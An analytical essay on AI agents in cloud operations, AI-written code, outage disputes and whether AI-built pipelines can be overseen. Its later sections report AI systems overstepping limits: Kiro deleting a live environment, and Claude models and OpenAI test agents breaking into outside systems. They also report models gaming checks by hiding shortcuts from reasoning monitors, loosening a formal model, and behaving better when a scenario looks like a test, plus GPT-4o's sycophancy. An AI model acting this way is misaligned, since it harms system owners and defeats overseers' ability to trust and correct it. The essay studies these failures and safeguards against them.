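The figures for RCACopilot and Meta's system come from studies that compared the systems' answers with known causes. Most newer figures come from companies promoting products. The Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft uses and sells to customers, can investigate incidents and make repairs. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that it had 1,300 agents, which had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents and were freeing up over 20,000 engineering hours a month. In April, Microsoft reported the same number of incidents but said the agents had freed up more than 50,000 hours over nine months, or about 5,600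 a month. These figures could both be true if use had grown sharply, or the two teams may have counted differently. In August, Microsoft (2026) wrote that the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across 3,000 internal services.

An agent can process an incident without resolving it, so the last figure mainly shows that Microsoft uses the agent widely. The announcements don't give the share of diagnoses that were wrong or compare similar incidents with and without the agent. The figure for hours saved depends on Microsoft's estimate of how long engineers would have taken without the agent.

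AWS and the monitoring company Datadog sell similar agents. According to GeekWire, another Microsoft product, the Azure Copilot Observability Agent, investigates alerts but leaves every repair to people.

### Repairs without approval

The Azure SRE Agent has two modes. In review mode, it proposes an action and a person must approve it. In autonomous mode, it can take actions that the customer has approved in advance. Microsoft suggests autonomous mode for repeatable work, such as restarting unhealthy services, adding capacity, rolling back failed releases and correcting settings that have drifted from their known values.

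These actions are usually easy to reverse, but not always safe. When Microsoft's automation restarted overloaded programs in Sweden in September 2026, it left fewer of them to handle requests. Agents therefore need the same limits as other automation on how much they may change and how fast.

An agent can still make a harmful change after a person approves it. In a Microsoft demonstration, a web application could not reach its database because someone had turned off public access to it. The agent found the cause and, after a person clicked to approve, turned public access back on and added a firewall rule. This was the right repair in the demonstration, but in a real company somebody might have turned off public access for security, and an engineer who approved the change in a hurry could reopen the database to attackers. The person approving needs to know why the setting changed, which monitoring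 data may not show. Agents have also caused outages, which operators have to weigh against the time that agents save.

### Whether wrong diagnoses do more harm than good

Critics object that a plausible but wrong diagnosis misleads engineers and wastes their time. Suppose engineers take 60 minutes to diagnose an incident without an agent and 10 minutes to check an agent's answer. If the agent is right half the time and the engineers recognise every wrong answer, they need 40 minutes on average. If each wrong answer misleads them for another 40 minutes, the average rises to 60 and the agent saves no time. The benefit depends on how quickly engineers reject wrong answers as well as on how often the agent is right.

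Agents' mistakes can be hard to reject because they are often based on real observations. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents they tested tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, a program crashed because a database had the wrong password. Agents often attributed the crash to the program's low memory limit, although a basic connection to the database succeeded and only the application's connection failed. One agent considered the password several times but still chose memory as the cause. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports the same tendency in the OpenRCA agent, which also often failed to examine all the files.

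People settle on wrong explanations too. Cloudflare's engineers wrongly suspected an attack in November 2025, and Roblox's wrongly suspected faulty hardware. Lu and colleagues studied 5,000 investigations by AI agents and found that in the failed ones, the agent tended to drift to unrelated services, repeat shallow queries or ignore important evidence. They then added a check to keep the agent's reasoning tied to evidence and another to verify its conclusion. The share of incidents in which the agent named the right service rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and benchmark.

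None of these studies measured how long wrong answers delay engineers in real incidents. An operator could measure this by withholding the agent's answer in a random half of minor incidents and comparing repair times. Until one does, the objection is strongest for unfamiliar failures, where agents do worst and engineers have the least experience to judge the agents' answers.

### Using one opaque system to explain another

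Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, so using one may give engineers a second system they don't understand. The usual reply is that they only need to check the answer. In the shop investigation, an engineer can open the network policy and see that it blocks the ports, however the agent found it. *JustDiag!* (2026) builds on this idea with agents that record the evidence for each explanation, the alternatives they considered, any remaining contradictions, and whether they had solved the case or were still uncertain when they stopped.

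This reply works well when the cause is a single visible fact, but it is weaker when the cause is an interaction, because the engineer has to check a chain of events. According to Lu and colleagues, agents tested on OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the original benchmark, identified a correct service in 76.0% of cases but followed a verified path from the fault to the symptoms in only 61.5%. Fu and colleagues cite a larger gap on *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which also grades evidence. Agents were 76% accurate on it but completed the chain of evidence only 38% of the time. An engineer who accepts a correct answer with a faulty explanation may fix the immediate problem but end up with a worse mental model of the system.

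Agents also work from the same dashboards, logs and traces as people, so they have many of the same blind spots. In SREGym's metastable failures, the resource limit produced no errors and did not appear in the traces. Agents usually found the fault that triggered the collapse, but none worked out how it interacted with the resource limit. An agent can read far more data than a person, but it would have had little to read during the AWS outage of December 2021, when the monitoring data was missing.

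## Changes written or made by AI in production

AI systems also write much of the new software that operators run, and some change live systems directly. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI had generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. This figure covers only new code, and engineers have to approve what the AI generates (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). AI's share of all running code is much lower. If a company with 100 million lines of code adds 10 million in a year, and AI writes 75% of the new lines, AI has written about 7% of the total.

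In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. A developer who wrote half of a function and let AI finish it could count the whole function. This estimate doesn't measure the share of changes to live systems that AI makes, since many of those changes are to settings rather than code.

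AI also increases the number of changes. Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then revised its testing, observability and rollback capacity to keep up.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers could proceed without the second person's approval they would normally need. A senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, which were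 "small but entirely foreseeable". Another involved Amazon Q Developer, also an Amazon AI tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers the newspaper's account and Amazon's reply.

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In another statement, it said only that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, so the incident could have affected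 something internal.

The two accounts of the December incident are mostly compatible. The permissions made it possible to delete the environment, and the agent chose to do so. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it by hand, though it is unclear whether an engineer would have made that choice. But an ordinary tool deletes an environment only when someone tells it to, so permissions that are acceptable for an engineer using one may be too broad for an agent. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which could catch a bad decision by either an engineer or an agent.

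### Amazon's retail outages

In early March 2026, some customers of Amazon's online shop could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". On 10 March, the retail business met to discuss a series of outages. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the contributing factors listed in the note also included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

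Amazon gave a milder account in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), saying that the meeting was a regular weekly review, that AWS was not involved in the outages, and that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and none involved AI-written code. An incident can be related to AI even if AI didn't write the code, for example if an engineer follows bad advice from an assistant. Still, a single incident is hard to reconcile with a "trend", unless the note's list described features of the whole series and AI was a feature of only one outage.

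The two sides also disagree about the remedy. The Financial Times reported on an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. The email may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or narrowed. At a company where AI generates most new code, such a rule would require senior engineers to review most of their junior colleagues' work.

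### The patching dispute of November 2026

At Amazon, the dispute was about changes that AI had made or helped to make. In November 2026, the claim was less direct. AI was finding so many security flaws that organisations were installing fixes too hastily, and the fixes were causing outages. Hochstein collected the reported causes of nine incidents from that month:

| Organisation | Date | Reported cause |
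|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | Defect in a July update |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Probably a new router |
| Workday | 13 November | Recovery site wrote to live databases |
| Anthropic | 13 November | Not reported |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Not reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug in its own hardware systems |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Patch for flaws in PHP |
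| Apple | 17 November | Internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | Not reported |

Only the NSA's outage was explicitly tied to a security patch. Its internal network for classified information was disrupted for three days after maintenance on PHP, a widely used programming language. The agency had urged others in October to install critical PHP patches. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected". After the network was working again, the agency staggered employees' arrivals because logging in put the most strain on it.

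It is less certain that AI had found the flaw. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported during the outage that this was still unknown. AI models had found thousands of software flaws over the preceding months (*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Deutscher, 2026), so this could have been one of them. If it was, the outage fits the claim well.

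The broader claim comes from a Washington Sun report, in which three unnamed people said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, adds that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. This increase shows that the pressure to patch is real, but the chances of an outage didn't necessarily grow eightfold, because customers install many of the fixes together. However, a larger bundle makes it harder to work out which fix broke something.

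Some evidence supports the claim about banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches had contributed to the banking outages as well as the NSA's. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later blamed AI-related security patching for recent glitches at banks. Moynihan is in a position to know about Bank of America, but a bank has a reason to prefer this explanation because it presents an outage as a side effect of protecting customers. A patch could have introduced or exposed JPMorgan's "software bug", but the bank's statement didn't mention one.

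The claim is a poor fit for the two most disruptive incidents. According to Deutscher, Microsoft's outage left 450 million users without email, and the FAA's led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Microsoft blamed neither AI nor an urgent security patch. About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds overwhelmed the FAA's network, and the agency suspects they began when it installed a router in Arkansas.

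At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Clayton called the incidents "unrelated" but also said that organisations were patching at an increasing rate. Representative James Walkinshaw replied that the outages were "not coincidences" because everyone was "frantically patching systems" (Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Both could be partly right, because the same pressure could have made several outages more likely without one triggering another. Some coverage went much further. The headline of Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, went on to say that AI had "caused" the outages, though the article describes system updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks.

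Patching more slowly might not be safer, even if hasty patches did cause several outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update because attackers can exploit a flaw once it is known. He expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. In the meantime, even a short staged release would expose many bad patches before they reached every machine.

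### Studies of AI-assisted delivery

News reports can't show whether AI makes outages more common, so researchers have studied many teams together. The best-known series of studies comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput (how much teams deliver) and a 7.2% fall in the stability of their releases, according to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026). DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) used nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data for the next report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. They found that AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. They describe AI as an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems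 of struggling ones.

These are correlations in what people report about their own work. A company that pushes its engineers to move faster might both adopt AI early and release carelessly, and its releases would then be unstable even if the AI wrote perfect code. DORA's Nathen Harvey partly blames this kind of pressure, and he told TechTarget that teams usually improve speed before stability.

A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), attributes more alarming figures to a 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI. Incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose by 242%, and monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet the post also says that AI users complete more coding tasks. The figures probably come from different data or different kinds of average. The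 DORA report's financial model is based on a much smaller increase in the share of changes that fail, from 5% to 6%.

Even that small rise matters when volume grows. A team that makes 1,000 changes a month with a 5% failure rate has 50 failures. If AI doubles the number of changes and the rate rises to 6%, the team has 120. Of the 70 extra failures, 50 would have occurred at the old rate.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has a stronger design. It uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compares changes in work at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same period at firms that had not. AI agents made programmers more productive, but much of the gain did not reach the firms' output because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer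 and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The comparison controls for constant differences between firms, but not for anything else a firm changed when it adopted AI. The results also concern review, not outages. Review has worked when a reviewer sends back a faulty change, but overloaded reviewers may start to approve changes without reading them properly.

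CircleCI, which sells software for testing and releasing code, analysed more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate on main branches, the shared versions of customers' code, had recovered from a five-year low. Teams were also repairing broken main branches sooner, though most were not delivering software any faster. A main branch that passes its tests can still cause an outage, but the recovery suggests that results from 2025 may not hold for newer tools and for teams that have adapted to them.

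### Why "AI caused it" is hard to establish

AI can contribute to an outage by writing faulty code, giving an engineer bad advice, running a harmful command, or finding a flaw that someone else then patches badly. Amazon's phrase "Gen-AI assisted changes" could include the first three, but its denial about "AI-written code" covers only the first. Each outage also has other causes. Kiro could delete the environment only because it had broad permissions, and those permissions might have stayed harmless for years if it had not tried.

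Like other automation, AI will be involved in many outages if it makes many changes, even if those changes are no riskier than a person's, so counting those outages doesn't help much in judging its risk. Comparing the failure rates of changes made by AI and by people is better, but engineers may give AI the easy tasks, which would make it look safer than it is.

An operator could settle the question for its own systems by randomly assigning similar tasks to engineers working with and without AI, sending all the changes through the same review and release process, and counting how many it had to roll back or repair. By the formula given earlier for canaries, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 changes in each group, which a hyperscale operator could collect quickly. Serious outages are much harder to study because detecting a rise from one to two per 100,000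 changes takes about 2.4 million changes in each group.

This experiment would miss harm caused by the number of changes, such as overloaded reviewers, because both groups would share the same reviewers. To measure that harm, the operator would have to introduce AI to whole divisions in a random order and compare their total outages. To test the patching claim, an operator could check whether patches it installed within a day failed more often than equally complex patches it tested for a week, and whether any extra failures outweighed the attacks that the faster patches prevented.

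### Code that no person has read

Google's engineers still approve the code that AI generates, but an engineer can approve code without reading it closely. At Anthropic, an engineer's or researcher's agents produce far more in a week than that person could read. A team that releases code without reading it has to rely on other checks, such as running automated tests, having another AI system review the code, simulating the system with injected faults, or comparing a canary with the old version.

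Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC* (software development lifecycle) argues that verification is the basis for trusting what agents build. It says most teams' bottleneck is now verifying and reviewing agents' work, which must become as fast as the coding. Develocity sells software to development teams, so it benefits if they accept this argument. The paper also only proposes a way to organise the work, which is not evidence that the resulting code is reliable.

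The checks are also less independent than they look. If tests catch 90% of faults and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the rest, 20 of every 1,000 faults get through. But if the same model wrote the code, the tests and the review, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way each time, and up to 100 could get through. Agents can also weaken a check to pass it. In the Specula study, one loosened a formal model until it matched the program's logs. A canary avoids part of this problem because it measures effects on real users, but it can't reveal faults that have not yet had any effect.

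To show that unread code is safe enough, a team would have to publish how many changes it released without reading them, how many failed, and how severe the failures were, along with the same figures for similar code that people did read. It would also have to report how long repairs took, because engineers who have never seen the code must start learning it during the outage or rely on an agent to explain it.

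## Whether AI-built pipelines can be run in the same way

An AI-built pipeline is a chain of data processing, training, testing and deployment whose code and settings come mostly from AI systems, and which people mostly haven't read. Billions of people already depend on cloud systems that nobody understands as a whole, so perhaps they could depend on such pipelines too. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

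1. Hyperscale operators run systems that nobody fully understands, with acceptable results, because certain conditions hold.
2. AI-built pipelines meet the same conditions, or engineers can change them so that they do.
3. Operators can therefore run AI-built pipelines safely without fully understanding them.

The practices described so far suggest five conditions:

- Faults soon show up in something that engineers measure.
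- The harm from a fault is limited and reversible.
- Someone can understand each part when the need arises.
- The parts don't adapt to the checks on them.
- Change is slow enough for people to learn from it.

Different people make different parts of this argument. The software vendor Develocity maintains that verification can be the basis for trusting what agents build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), claims more broadly that the danger of AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", alignment being the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers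 even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what is coming. The commenter who objected to Hochstein's telephone comparison disputed the second premise for a different reason, fearing that language models will write parts that nobody understands.

Few pipelines fit the definition yet. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research, but that people stay involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, though what this means depends heavily on what counts as leading. The evidence below therefore comes mainly from pipelines that people built, some with AI's help. An AI-built pipeline could have all the same faults, and its operators might be unable to consult anyone who wrote the code.

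### For whom outages are acceptable

Customers who keep paying a cloud provider may find its outages acceptable, or they may stay because switching providers would cost more than the next outage. Their staying is still the usual evidence that outages are acceptable. If a provider refunds 10% of the monthly fee after a bad outage, a shop that pays $2,000 a month gets $200 whether it lost $500 or $50,000 in sales, and the shop's own customers get nothing.

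Many of the people harmed never chose the provider. The patients whose doctors could not send them medication updates in November 2026 had no say in whether the clinic used Exchange Online, nor did Workday's locked-out employees in who ran the payroll. Operators could reduce outages by buying more spare capacity and releasing changes more slowly, and they have decided how much of this to do. "Acceptable" therefore means roughly that operators and their paying customers prefer the present rate of outages to spending more and releasing changes more slowly.

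The premise also depends on how bad the worst failure can be. Operators recovered from every cloud outage described earlier and could write a postmortem. Some people expect advanced AI to be capable of causing failures that nobody could recover from. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he added that "high" was not based on a calculation. If unrecoverable failures are possible, a record of only recoverable ones can't show that the same methods would prevent them. The cloud's standard may still be reasonable for a pipeline that produces something like a film recommender.

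### Faults that measurements miss

Most serious cloud faults soon cause errors, delays or crashes. Microsoft found that most catastrophic faults appear within an hour of a deployment. Some take much longer to appear, as the Windows defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage did. A typical fault leaves requests unanswered, and a program can count those requests.

A faulty model usually still produces answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it far too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the standard test results had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly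 off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured excessive agreement, and the company went ahead. After two days of monitoring how people used the new version, it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began a rollback.

OpenAI had compared a small group of users who received the update with the rest, as in a canary release, and the comparison favoured the faulty update. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A canary that measures how much users like the answers will therefore favour a model that is too agreeable. OpenAI also suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial alone, much as dark debt arises.

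*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that overlapped later that year, in August and September. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another, a wrong setting, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a latent compiler defect that could make the program that picks each next word miss the most likely one. An old workaround had hidden this defect until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

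The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Suppose 20% of normal answers and 40% of misrouted answers are unsatisfactory. The bug would then raise the overall rate of unsatisfactory answers from 20% to 20.16% at first, and to 23.2% at the peak. By the formula given earlier for canaries, engineers would have to grade about 980,000 answers from before the bug and another 980,000 from after it began to detect the first rise, and about 2,600 from each period to detect the second. If they compared the misconfigured servers directly with the others, they would need only about 80 answers from each group.

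So engineers can measure such faults if they know which groups to compare. In response, Anthropic planned to run its quality tests continuously on the live servers. This takes more work than counting errors because a person or another model has to grade every answer, and it would have helped OpenAI only if one of the tests had checked for excessive agreement.

### Harm that a rollback can't undo

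Rollback, the main remedy for cloud failures, can also work for a model. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI restored the previous version, which it had kept, in about 24 hours. This did not undo the consequences for anyone who had already acted on the flattering advice, but cloud outages also cause lasting harm.

Harm is harder to contain when a model acts on systems that its developer doesn't control, and a rollback can't undo an intruder's copying of data. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards and reached the internet because another organisation's test environment was misconfigured. The owners of the systems they accessed had not agreed to take part in the tests.

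Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mowshowitz notes that the company also told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back. If the misconfiguration alone caused the incidents, better isolation would be enough, as it probably would have been for Workday's recovery site. But if the models' behaviour contributed, the isolation has to withstand a program that may try many ways around it.

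A fault can also persist after the model that had it is replaced, because developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit misleading habits of reasoning this way. Suppose a company trains a new model every three months, each partly on its predecessor's output, and discovers a flaw after ten months. By then three later models may have it. The company can reinstall the old model in a day, but it may have to retrain all three later models to remove the flaw.

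Staged training is a partial solution. Engineers can try a change on a small model first, and save copies of a large model at intervals during training so they can return to the last good one. They also need a record of which models helped train or build which others. This is ordinary operational work, and it helps as long as the flaw appears in the small model or soon after the stage that caused it. A flaw that appears only in larger models will pass the small-model test, just as the Windows defect passed load tests on machines with fewer processor cores.

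### Understanding the parts

Cloud engineers cope without understanding the whole system because they can usually find and bring together people who understand the relevant parts. An AI-built pipeline contains models as well as ordinary code.

The code is the smaller problem. Even if nobody has read it, an engineer or an AI system can read it when something breaks. Anthropic's engineers traced the compiler defect to a single faulty operation, even though its symptoms changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

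Nobody can read a model in this way, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training. Interpretability researchers study what those numbers do. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into understandable components and explain how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering". Both teams changed their priorities without proving that a full explanation is impossible, but an operator planning a pipeline now can't assume that one will be available.

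Supporters of AI-built pipelines can reply that an operator needs only an explanation of the behaviour in question, and that AI can supply it on demand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do this. One language model turns a sample of another model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a short text. A second language model then tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the text must contain much of the same information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model's internal activity reflected a suspicion that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this.

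The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true explanation, so a text could be good enough to rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods. Engineers could test an explanation much as they test a prediction in a chaos experiment. If the text indicates that a model refused a request because of one phrase, they can change the phrase and see whether the model still refuses. Anthropic already uses similar tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

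Investigators also have to be able to query the model. In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved and had to rely largely on what the agents had written. Keeping a copy of every model that has acted in the world would fix this without any advance in interpretability.

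### Parts that adapt to the checks

A load balancer's health check doesn't change the server it tests. People may respond to checks, for instance when a team lowers its incident count by reporting fewer incidents, but the software stays the same until somebody installs a new version. Training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scores well. If a check affects the score, the model can learn to pass it while still having the fault the check was meant to detect.

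*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces on the way to an answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

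Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen an improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

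Redwood Research found that Anthropic, too, had repeatedly trained on written reasoning by accident. Redwood criticized this but noted that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its claims about risk, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

The same thing can happen to code without any training. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain a serious flaw, and a test catches 90 of those. If engineers discard the 90, 10 of the remaining 910 changes are flawed, or about 1.1%. If the agents instead revise the 90 until they pass the test, and half of the revisions merely hide the flaw from it, 55 of the 1,000 changes are flawed, or 5.5%. The test still catches 90% of the flaws in first drafts, so engineers can't detect the increase from that rate.

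Models can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone is checking or scoring the model, and found that it increased in tests of safety and ability and in games. OpenAI does not consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around a safeguard. In one Anthropic test that Henry describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the harmful action and often remarked that the scenario looked artificial. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model sometimes took the harmful action. Anthropic's interpretation was that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even so, the original score made the model look better behaved than it would have been if it had believed the scenario was real.

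### Separate checkers and held-out tests

One remedy is to keep checks separate from what they check. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4o to read the written reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and look for shortcuts in programming tasks. GPT-4o was an effective monitor, and it worked far better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and results. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Light training of this kind improved the agent, but with more of it the agent learned to take shortcuts while keeping them out of its reasoning.

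A separate checker is therefore useful only if its verdicts stay out of training. The model's written reasoning also has to stay informative, and it may be becoming less so. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Held-out tests are tests that developers don't use to train a model or to choose between its versions. They are the nearest equivalent of a canary's real users, whose requests nobody wrote with the new code in mind. Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. If each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, engineers who test 20 flawed versions and release any that pass have about a 64% chance of releasing at least one. An AI-built pipeline could easily produce 20 versions in a night,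 so it would use up held-out tests much faster than human developers do. Someone outside the pipeline has to write new tests and keep them secret from the agents.

These precautions make adaptation slower and easier to notice. Cloud operators never had to solve this problem for their servers, so their record provides little evidence of how well the precautions would work over years.

### Time to learn

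A large cloud changes hundreds of times a day, but most releases roll out gradually and alter only a small part of the system, so what engineers learned from last year's outages mostly still applies. By contrast, a new model can change the behaviour of everything that uses it. If the model also writes the next pipeline, any fault it has can spread before people know about it.

Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The November essay adds a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

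The faults described earlier give some idea of what each wait would catch. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within days of the release. Anthropic began to fix its routing bug 30 days after it appeared. The Windows defect took more than three months to cause any harm. A 14-day wait would have caught the GPT-4o problem, and a 60-day wait would also have caught the routing bug, but even a 90-day wait would have missed the Windows defect. Repairs take time too, and the median repair after an incident at Wikimedia took more than 60 days. A wait helps only if people are using or testing the model in the meantime.

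Critics consider the proposal far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. They calculate a delay of 37 days for the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14 days so inadequate that they are almost beyond comment. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's forecasting model,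 so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

These figures measure how much later powerful AI would arrive. The time people have to study each model before it helps build the next matters more to an operator, and a 60-day wait would give them 60 days per model, however small the total delay. But if a stronger model appeared every month, two would always be waiting, and the same people would have to study both. They would also need to agree beforehand on which findings would extend the wait. Amazon's pipeline has alarm thresholds that stop a release without anyone having to argue for it. Without similar thresholds, a waiting period could end while people were still debating their findings.
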